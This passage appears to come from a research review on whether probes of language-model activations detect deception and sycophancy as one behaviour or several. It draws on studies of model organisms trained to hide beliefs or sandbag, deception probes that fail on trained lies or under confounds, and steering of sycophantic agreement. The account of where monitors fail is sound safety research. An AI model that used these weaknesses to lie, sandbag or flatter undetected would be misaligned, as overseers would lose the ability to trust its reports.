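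The control for a detection probe is harmless text that resembles the behaviour it is meant to detect. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on sarcasm, games in which the user asks for wrong answers only, and actors rehearsing deceptive lines. The probes often flagged these cases, although nobody was being deceived. Natarajan and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that the scores of their probes for non-deceptive behaviour clustered separately from those of their deception probes, so the deception probes were not simply responding to any unusual instruction. They may still be detecting instructions about deception rather than deception itself.

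### Whether the model lied at all

Even a perfectly matched dataset is misleading if its labels are wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and found little evidence that these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might be giving a learned response without any belief. They also had a language model re-check the labels in a published dataset where models give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, supposedly on purpose. Its labels differed from the published ones for 34% of the "lying" answers and 13% of the "honest" ones.

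Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind reasons privately that the user is female but denies knowing this when asked. The researchers discarded replies whose written reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, then looked for the belief in new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. These organisms behaved as intended in 60% of such cases when trained from the older Qwen model and 78% when trained from the newer one. Organisms trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

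They compared detectors on these organisms and on models they had only prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognised as honest, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
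| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the detectors detected prompted lies better in more capable models, across 31 models from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The results on the organisms show that little can be inferred from that trend about lies that come from training.

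Cooney and colleagues stress that the "Did you lie?" probe keeps the most signal. But its AUROC on the organisms is the same as the instruction probe's, so its advantage seems to come largely from a threshold that happened to carry over better. Training also doesn't explain all of the drops. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, the instruction probe and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.50 and 0.51, which is about chance. Those two detectors therefore fail on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. Only the "Did you lie?" probe worked on the prompted model, scoring 0.85, so only its decline on the organisms points to an effect of training.

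A language model that judged the organisms' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie. This problem is hard to avoid because anyone who verifies a hidden belief has already detected the lie by some method, so the verified cases are likely to be easier to detect than the ones that matter most. Asking the model directly is a poor alternative. Before any special training, Llama-3.3-70B confessed to hidden behaviours it did not have on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

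The check is simpler for factual lies. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times with no incentive to lie and dropped the questions the model did not answer correctly. Such checks cannot reveal every failure, because probes tuned to inner conflict may miss a model that sees its harmful conduct as right, as Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*.

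### A design for three families in three settings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has different internal representations for sycophancy, reward hacking and false reports about its own work. If the settings are coding, spreadsheets and literature searches, the data should cover all nine combinations of behaviour and setting.

Each task should make all three behaviours possible. In a coding task, the user is wrong about the cause of a bug, the instructions require a slow check that the model could skip and then claim to have run, and the tests are easy to pass by hard-coding the answers. In a spreadsheet task, the user misunderstands a formula, one step is tedious, and the automatic check covers only the final total. In a literature search, the user misremembers a finding, the instructions require the model to open every paper, and the grader counts keywords. A probe then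 cannot identify the kind of misbehaviour from the prompt alone, and no prompt tells the model to misbehave.

The researcher samples many replies to each task and keeps tasks that yield both good and bad replies. The researcher then uses logs to see which checks the model ran and how it passed the tests. For sycophancy, the researcher also asks the factual question without the user's claim, and drops tasks where the model doesn't answer correctly. Replies that combine two behaviours get both labels and are left out of the main comparison. Each setting needs tasks from at least two independent authors, and replies should match in length across families.

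The researcher holds out each of the three settings in turn and trains on the other two. Each round trains a classifier that names the family of a bad reply, and three detectors that each tell one family from good replies. The researcher chooses layers, pooling rules and thresholds using only the training settings. The researcher then repeats the rounds with a word-count classifier, and many times with family labels shuffled within each setting. Directions for an irrelevant contrast, such as formal against casual replies, show how well a real but unrelated difference can separate the families.

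With equal numbers of each family, guessing gives an accuracy of one third. These are the main possible results in a held-out setting:

| Naming the family | Detecting misbehaviour | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| well above one third and above the word-count classifier | works for all three | separate representations that carry over between settings |
| about one third | works for all three | evidence against separation |
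| one family clear, the other two confused | works for all three | evidence against separating those two |
| above one third, but no better than the word-count classifier | works for all three | undecided, since wording could explain it |
| about one third | fails | undecided, since nothing carried over |

Before treating an accuracy of one third as evidence against separation, the researcher should test the family classifier on new tasks from the settings it was trained on. If it works there, the model may have separate representations specific to each setting, and the result is evidence only against a separation that holds across settings. If it fails there too, despite plenty of examples, the case against a linear separation is stronger.

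A second test uses the cosine similarity between directions. Each of the nine combinations of family and setting has a difference-of-means direction, computed against good replies to the same tasks. If the families are separate, the direction for false reports in coding should be more similar to the one for false reports in spreadsheets than to the one for sycophancy in coding. The opposite result would count against separation, because the setting would then matter more than the family. To get a null distribution, the researcher reassigns the three family labels within each setting, which can group the nine directions in 36 ways. Even a perfect match therefore has a 1 in 36 chance of arising by accident, and a fourth setting would reduce that to 1 in 216.

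## Whether deception is one kind or several

Researchers have run more tests of this sort on deception than on any other misbehaviour. They have probed for false statements, lies told to please a user, denials of dangerous knowledge, omissions and bluffs. They disagree about whether a model represents these in one way, as the first prominent result suggested, or in many.

### A probe trained on instructions

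In February 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They presented each true fact to Llama-3.3-70B as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and trained a logistic-regression probe to tell which instruction the model had been given. Bajwa and Poesio explain that the difference between the two versions was meant to represent the model's intention to finish the fact deceptively.

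They then tested the probe on situations very different from reciting facts, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC on tests like these was above 0.96, according to Natarajan and colleagues, who later borrowed the design. A probe trained only on recited facts could apparently detect lies that served a purpose, which is good evidence of a shared component. But it also flagged some completely honest replies.

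Later work found more serious limits. This probe did worse than chance when von Klinski and colleagues put true and false replies after the same persona prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that probes from the same paper as this probe gave false alarms on sarcasm and rehearsed lines. A version for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.374 on MASK questions in which the model is under pressure to deny a fact it knows.

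These failures don't necessarily mean that the lies are of different kinds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on role-play scenes in which a character has a reason to lie, and it scored 0.819 on the test where the first probe fell to 0.438. Changing the training data while keeping almost the same method therefore removed much of the failure.

Changing the layer can matter even more. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that four open-weight models produced themselves. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer. An instruction-trained probe scored 0.109 on these denials at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.936 at layer 40. (Even at layer 40 it caught none of the 139 lies when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers.)

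### Five types of truth and two unusual types of lie

Ying and colleagues tested how well a probe for one type of truth works on other types. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They used about 4,000 ethical examples and 1,200 of each other type. They also included the older tests on insider trading, sandbagging and role-played lies, and two new datasets of lies.

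The first new dataset contains sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert who favours a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the expert's, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest example, the expert favours the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest replies just by recognising agreement.

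In the second dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label false statements as honest and true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four. A probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. The probes also did well on the older honesty tests in most cases, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two new datasets. Transfer failed in the other direction too, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe, and Ying and colleagues conclude that there is a general direction that narrow training fails to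 find.

The expectation-inverted result has a simpler explanation than a special kind of lying. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 1 if the statement is what the user asked for and −1 if it isn't. When the user asks for a fact, honest replies are at (1, 1) and lies at (−1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2). In the expectation-inverted data, "honest" replies are at (−1, 1) and "lies" at (1, −1). The first probe gives both a score of 0, so its AUROC is 0.5, even though the model represents truth and the user's request the same way in both datasets.

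Training on equal amounts of both datasets gives the direction (0, 2), which classifies every example correctly without using whether the statements are true. The real joint probe must be more complicated, because what the user wants doesn't distinguish the sycophantic lies from their honest matches. It can't rely on truth alone either, since a true statement counts as honest in one dataset and as a lie in another. Von Klinski and colleagues treat sensitivity to instructions as a fault in a lie detector, but a probe scores better on the expectation-inverted labels if it has that sensitivity.

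The low scores are therefore a poor reason to count expectation-inverted lying as a separate kind of deception. Many people also would not call a requested falsehood honest.

 Without that dataset, sycophantic lying is the only clear exception in the study.

Sycophantic lies were also closer to other falsehoods before the model was trained for chat. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on the sycophantic lies. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 0.74 before and 0.59 after. This comparison penalised large weights more strongly than the main experiments did, which probably explains why the 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.62 here but about 0.55 in the main experiments.

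Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because chat training changes many things at once. It does show that the distance between two kinds of lie can change with training. An AUROC of 0.74 is still weak, so chat training can't be the only reason for the poor transfer.

### Sixteen types of deception

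Natarajan and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Ying and colleagues, namely that deception is heterogeneous and needs a separate probe for each threat. Their case rests mainly on the rise in average AUROC from 0.689 with the generic probe to 0.797 with the best type-specific probe, chosen in hindsight. The gain varies enormously between datasets:

| Test dataset | Generic probe | Best type-specific probe |
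|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The largest gain, on known facts, may have little to do with types of deception. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is allowed to omit or downplay information, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the generic probe reacts when a reply departs from what the role calls for, and that the overt-lie probe is more sensitive to whether the answer is correct. If so, the overt-lie probe is only a better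 lie detector, and its advantage is not evidence that lying under pressure is a separate kind of deception.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether specialised probes detect the types they are named after by having the model produce honest and deceptive replies for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in 8 of the 16 cases. Random rankings would produce about three such cases, so the probes match their types more often than chance, but not consistently. The matching probe beat the generic probe in 12 cases. Some of the best scores were not specific to the matching probe. For example, the evasion probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on evasion, but many other probes also did very well on it.

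The probes' scores on the test datasets fell into four groups, apart from the harmless controls. Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie form a tight group, with an average correlation of 0.85. Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth and dishonesty under pressure form a looser one, at 0.53. Backstab, hoax and pretense form a third, at 0.59, and counterfeit is in a group by itself. Evasion and forgery have no obvious common feature that concealment lacks, so these groups may reflect how the instructions happened to be worded.

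Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices, and found that performance depended mostly on the instruction. The system prompt, which contains the instruction, explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC (71.0% in Llama-3.3-70B), while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The facts in each training pair are identical, so only the instruction can produce a difference between the two classes. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject, but the result would fit equally well if the probes detected the instruction's wording or tone.

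A split-half test gives the specialised probes somewhat better support. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The best instruction therefore differs between datasets. Someone building a monitor could use this if they had labelled examples of the deception they wanted to detect. However, the differences could come from the settings as much as from the deception.

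### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

A shorter list of types is easier to test properly. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) divided lies into fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using examples from the DolusChat dataset. They trained logistic-regression probes on each type and on a mixture, then tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets at 20% and 66% of the way through the model's layers.

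No single type of training produced the best probe on every test. At the shallower depth, training on exaggeration worked best for a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false, training on fabrication for wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, and training on omission for denials of hazardous knowledge. At the deeper depth, fabrication was best for the game, and omission was best for both the wrong answers and the denials. For a model hiding the user's gender, the best probe at both depths was trained without any DolusChat examples. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so some of these rankings could be noise.

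The mixture was never the best choice, which seems to contradict the success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe. But Ying and colleagues tested that probe on new examples from its training datasets, whereas Moustafa and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar datasets. The three types of lie in the mixture also come from one source, so combining them adds hardly any variety in format or setting.

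Training probes on a mix of datasets from different settings seems to help them generalise. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on six datasets, five from Liars' Bench and one of honest and dishonest instructions. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. When the researchers trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the average was 0.850. Some of that gain may come from having more training examples. More variety did not always help, since asking role-playing models a wider range of questions did not improve the directions the researchers built from role-play.

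Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B tells on instruction with lies it tells because the scenario gives it a reason to. At layer 35, the directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, so they overlap substantially. (The paper compares these figures with 0.011 for random directions, which is a weak null for the reasons given earlier.)

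Probes transferred better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones than the other way round. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. One likely reason is that an instruction to lie gives a probe a shortcut. In the spontaneous data, the same sort of scenario can lead to an honest or a deceptive reply, so the probe has to use something else, which is also present in instructed lies.

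Luikham also tested separation directly by training classifiers to label replies as fabrications, omissions or honest. A classifier trained on spontaneous replies correctly labelled 100% of instructed fabrications, 92% of instructed omissions and 94% of instructed honest replies. One trained on instructed replies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The first result is some of the better evidence that a model represents two types of deception differently, because the classifier still distinguished them in a new setting. But invented and incomplete answers also read differently, so a classifier that sees only the text might do as well.

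The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini's agent runs, so it shows that one model's activations can reveal another model's false reports. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943, but most of the positive cases were falsifications, so this is weak evidence that the three share a representation.

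### Lies about what the model knows

Denials of knowledge allow an unusually strict test, because an honest denial and a lie can use the same words. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows it. But in Al Zami and colleagues' data for Llama-3.3-70B, nearly all the lies in the hazardous-knowledge dataset are denials and most of the honest replies are not, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

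The researchers therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials that all consist of that one sentence. They first tried directions built from role-play by subtracting the average activation for honest characters from the average for deceptive ones. Three such directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72. Random directions reached 0.733 at the upper end of their range, so these scores are not evidence that the role-play directions detect the lies.

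Next, they built a direction without using any lies the model had told. They collected 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after every question. The difference between the two averages scored 0.793 on the identical sentences, above the range of the random directions. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the corresponding direction scored 0.840, and the random directions' range ended at 0.755. The corresponding direction narrowly passed this test in Qwen2.5-72B and failed it in Gemma-3-27B, where only 34 lies were available.

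So a lie about one's own knowledge can be detectable where a general "deceiver" direction fails, at least in Llama. In Mistral, one of the role-play directions also passed the test, so the two are not always separate. The knowledge direction may represent only whether the model knows the answer, rather than deception. A monitor can still infer the lie if the direction indicates that the model knows the answer and the text denies it. The lies and honest denials also answer different questions, so differences between the questions could account for part of the result.

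These experiments also suggest another explanation for the scores far below chance in Moustafa and colleagues' study. Their fabrication-trained probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge, except for one that relied on a follow-up question. They conclude that the model represents this kind of lie as the reverse of a direct fabrication. But if a probe scores modest, cautious wording as more honest, it will also score denials as more honest than confident answers, whether or not the denials are true. Repeating the test on identical sentences would help distinguish the two explanations.

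### A geometry shared between models

*Rift* argues more strongly than the other studies that deception is one kind, with a geometry that is partly universal across models, ways of eliciting lies, and languages. Activations from different models can't be compared directly, since they differ in length and their entries have no common meaning. *Rift* therefore describes each activation by its cosine similarity to that model's own activations for 48 neutral prompts. The prompts are the same for every model, so one probe can use the 48 similarities from any model.

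Lie-detection probes trained on one of three small models and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933. When the method of eliciting lies also changed, from a fiction game to a bluffing game, the average fell to 0.821. A probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones in the same model.

The first result is less certain because the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers. When the honest prompts were padded to match, transfer between Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2 remained good, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, with one AUROC falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. *Rift* does not settle whether this was due to length or to Phi-3's sensitivity to the padding. The result across languages held up under the same control.

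*Rift* also proposes a measure that doesn't depend on a direction. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of a matrix of the model's activations, from largest to smallest, the residual rank is

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Residual rank is high when eight directions are not enough to describe most of the model's activity. In a small GPT-2 model trained to lie after a trigger word, it was 0.165 for lies and 0.076 for honest answers. In a second model, trained to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones, it was 0.077. *Rift* interprets the difference as a sign of conflict between what the model has learned and what it outputs. However, only the lies followed the trigger word, so the word itself could have raised the figure.

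A better test compared a bluffing game, in which the model invents its own lie, with a cooperative version of about the same length. Residual rank was higher for the lie in all 35 pairs across two models. That makes conflict a plausible common feature of several ways of lying. But residual rank measures how widely activity is spread, not where it is, so two lies could both raise it without sharing a direction.

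*Rift* tests transfer across models, languages and games but hardly varies the deception, which is its main weakness on the question of whether deception is one kind or several. In every case the model has a simple fact available and follows a prompt that calls for a falsehood. The results support a common representation of this kind of lie, or of the request for it, but are not evidence about omission, sycophancy or spontaneous concealment.

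### Distinct kinds or narrow training

If deception is a single kind that probes detect imperfectly when trained on narrow data, better training data should improve detection of a type of lie even when it includes no examples of that type. Von Klinski and colleagues provide the clearest case. One earlier probe, trained on true and false statements in a chat format, scored 0.885 on persona replies under a shared prompt and 0.105 when the true answer broke a formatting instruction. Their own probe, trained with one more topic and with questions accompanied by a demand for the wrong answer, scored 0.976 and 1.000 on the same tests. The persona lies had looked partly distinct because the earlier training data did not force probes to separate truth from obedience.

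Al Zami and colleagues got better results by pooling datasets, and Luikham found that probes trained on spontaneous lies transfer almost perfectly to instructed ones. These results make it risky to infer a new kind of deception from a probe's failure, because several failures that once looked like evidence for separate kinds turned out to depend on the training data or the layer.

Narrow training explains other results less well. Probes trained on four types of truth together still scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. Role-play directions that ranked most other lies well could not separate true from false denials in Llama when the wording was fixed. Luikham's classifiers distinguished fabrication from omission across settings. None of these results is conclusive, but they come from different models and methods, and all involve something other than a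 plain false statement about the world.

Ying and colleagues think both readings are partly right, with some directions common to all types of truth, some to a few and some to only one. Their experiments on removing directions support this. The view is sensible, but it fits almost any pattern of transfer, so a transfer test can't count against it unless researchers specify in advance which types should share a direction.

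The disagreement is also partly about what a deception detector should detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers replacing strategic deception with a broader target, any falsehood that the model states knowingly, partly because such falsehoods are easier to elicit. The existing evidence for a common representation is strongest for this target. But this target requires a false claim, and an agent can deceive its user without making one, for example by leaving a failed test out of its report.

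The evidence therefore favours a large shared component for plain factual lies, with omission, sycophantic lies and denials of knowledge as the best candidates for partly separate kinds. There is little support for anything close to sixteen kinds. A developer whose deception probe fails on a new dataset should first check for confounds in the training data and try other layers, since a confound or a poor choice of layer is easier to fix than a missing category. Neither step is sure to help with lies that a model has learned through training. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on these than on prompted lies.

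## Whether sycophancy divides into separate behaviours

Probes for other kinds of falsehood do badly on sycophantic lies, so sycophancy may be a separate kind of misaligned behaviour. But the term covers both giving in to a user on a point of fact and calling the user brilliant, and these may have little in common in the model's internal representations.

### Four behaviours and their honest counterpart

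Vennemeyer and colleagues define sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, when the model can give the right answer. Genuine agreement is agreement with a true claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, whether or not the answer is right. For example, a model might call the user's question about 18 − 12 "truly insightful" and then answer it correctly.

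*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) further divides sycophantic agreement by whether the dispute is about fact or opinion. In factual sycophancy, the model drops a correction when the user objects. In one example, a user claims that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, gets corrected and replies, "That's not correct." The model then apologises and says that it is malfunctioning. In opinion sycophancy, the model gives up a neutral or opposing position and endorses the user's opinion. For example, a user complains that museums are turning art history into marketing and rejects a reply that defends curators. The model then calls its defence overly optimistic.

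### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues built their cases from simple sums and eight sets of factual statements. They varied whether the user's claim was true, whether the reply agreed with it and whether the reply contained praise. They kept an item only if the model, when asked neutrally, gave the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and assigned it at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best answer. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor to make the praise clearly excessive. Some control replies contained remarks like "That's a passable question", which resemble praise but are not flattering.

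In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are nearly identical in the early layers (cosine about 0.99) but diverge by the middle layers (cosine below 0.2). The direction for praise stays nearly at right angles to both in every layer. The same pattern appeared in the individual datasets and in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier correctly labelled 58% of sycophantic agreements in the early layers and mislabelled nearly all the rest as genuine, but in late layers it correctly labelled 93%.

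Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each direction to test whether it could change one behaviour alone. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest change in any other behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The corresponding figures were 10.4 and 1.5 in Qwen3-4B, and 7.1 and 0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Praise was harder to change alone in the Llama model, where steering with the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

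The effects were much smaller on harder questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, and strong steering lowered that rate by only 4.5 percentage points in one direction and raised it by 2.9 in the other. Steering was still selective, since it changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points.

The results for praise come from a test in which Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier scored how positive the result was. A direction for general positive sentiment could do well on this test without having much to do with flattery.

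Independent evidence suggests that agreement about facts is separate from other sycophantic behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of a model's billions, that most supported factual sycophancy. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to the user on 38% of questions instead of 57%, and Qwen2.5-7B on 29% instead of 51%. But overly positive feedback on users' work did not decline in either model, and the tendency to validate users' feelings and accept their framing fell by no more than a point or two. The feedback tests were small, and removing random weights shifted some of their scores by nine points, so they could have missed a modest effect.

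People who read a model's replies may still see sycophancy as one trait. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds three facets of sycophancy (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share an underlying construct. Models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three. But a prompt that asks for all three at once would raise all three scores even if each facet had its own mechanism.

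### One agreement signal or two

The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement has a simpler explanation than two kinds of agreement. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, every sycophantic agreement is a false reply and every genuine agreement is a true one. Suppose a model represents only whether a reply agrees with the user, in the first entry of an activation, and whether the reply is true, in the second:

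| Reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, −1) |
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) |
| Correct disagreement | (−1, 1) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−1, −1) |

If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to (1, −1) and (1, 1). Their cosine is 0, even though both contain the same agreement signal. In early layers, before the model has computed what is true, the second entries would be close to zero and the cosine close to 1.

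The selective steering also follows. When the user's claim is false, adding (1, −1) favours the agreeing reply through both entries, because that reply agrees with the user and is false. When the claim is true, the agreeing reply gains as much from the first entry as it loses from the second, so genuine agreement does not change.

Holding the reply fixed could test this explanation on the same data. "18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic agreement if the user said 5 and incorrect disagreement if the user said 6. Subtracting the average for incorrect disagreement from the average for sycophantic agreement therefore isolates the effect of agreeing when the reply is false. Subtracting correct disagreement from genuine agreement does the same for true replies. In the example, both differences are (2, 0), so their cosine is 1. A much lower cosine in the middle layers of a real model would be good evidence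 for two kinds of agreement. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), which presents a method for steering sycophancy, notes a related problem, that comparing activations on supplied answers may mix sycophancy with the identity of the answer.

Some evidence suggests that sycophantic and honest agreement differ in more than whether the claim is true. The truth probes that Ying and colleagues tested barely distinguished sycophantic from honest agreement with an expert. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that their sycophancy direction had limited overlap with known directions for truthfulness. But truth may be a much stronger cue in Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, which pairs very easy questions with prewritten replies. Without steering, the model hardly ever agreed with a false claim on these questions, so it would rarely have produced the sycophantic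 examples itself.

Steering with a direction that captures agreement in general affects both kinds of agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B with the difference between its average activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. Where the model had agreed with two opposite claims, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, steering cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, although the model had initially agreed with both groups of statements about equally often. This is compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' selective steering, because Buchan's direction corresponds to the first entry in the example, which both kinds of agreement share.

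Buchan also found that activations before sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. However, the sycophantic cases were mostly about taste and the factual ones about settled science, so the subspaces may differ because of the topics.

### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues generated 3,000 conversations of each subtype. GPT-5-mini wrote the user's claim and the first reply, and the user then objected with one of ten stock phrases. The model being studied wrote the final reply, which GPT-5 labelled as sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. The final datasets had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each subtype and model, matched for average length. A human annotator checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 88% of them.

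They trained probes on one subtype and tested them on the other, then did the same with difference-of-means steering vectors. The steering figures below are the largest percentage-point changes in the rate of sycophantic replies.

| Test | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the factual probe on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
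| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Change in factual sycophancy with the factual vector | 68 | 22 |
| Change in factual sycophancy with the opinion vector | 64 | 11 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy with the opinion vector | 80 | 59 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy with the factual vector | 82 | 19 |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

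In Gemma, probes and vectors derived from one subtype work almost as well on the other. In Llama, when they are applied to the other subtype, the probes lose much of their accuracy and the vectors lose half or more of their effect. A probe trained on both subtypes scored at least 0.92 on each in both models, so a study that reported only that probe would have missed the difference.

Gemma's representation of sycophancy may appear unified partly because of how its replies are worded. A classifier that used only the words of the text had an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual cases and 0.91 on its opinion cases, almost as good as the probes. The published examples contain stock openings that such a classifier could use. Gemma's sycophantic replies open with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" in a case about the Nile and "You're right to push back" in one about museums. Its non-sycophantic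 replies about Christian doctrine and mathematics both begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." A probe that had learnt these openings would transfer well between facts and opinions, and a vector that made them more likely could change the judge's verdict on both. Baez and colleagues report the word-based scores only within each subtype. Training the word-based classifier on factual cases and testing it on opinion cases would show how much of the transfer could come from wording alone.

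For Llama, the word-based scores were lower, at 0.88 and 0.84, so its probes were probably detecting more than the words. But a probe that relies on features of one dataset will also transfer badly, so the low transfer scores are weaker evidence of separate representations than they seem. The steering results are better evidence, because the opinion vector worked well on opinions and poorly on facts.

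The two models also wrote their own replies, so each was tested on different text. Gemma gave in on 74% of the factual conversations and 26% of the opinion ones, while Llama gave in on 34% and 44%. Running both models on the same replies would help show whether the difference comes from how they represent sycophancy or from what they write.

Whatever its cause, the difference matters to anyone who uses a fixed list of behaviour families. Suppose a developer trains a probe on factual sycophancy and holds out opinion sycophancy as an unfamiliar family. In Gemma the probe scores 0.91 on the held-out family, which the developer could mistake for generalisation to a new kind of misbehaviour if the two families are really one. In Llama it scores 0.61. A list validated on one model may therefore group another model's behaviours wrongly, so researchers need to repeat the transfer tests on each model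 they want to monitor. Agreement between models is not conclusive either. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same split in five models, but they used the same design for all of them, so any confound in that design would affect all five results.

### Situations and motives

These categories all describe the circumstances of a conversation, such as who is right or whether a fact exists. A model could represent each of those circumstances differently and still agree with the user for the same reason every time.

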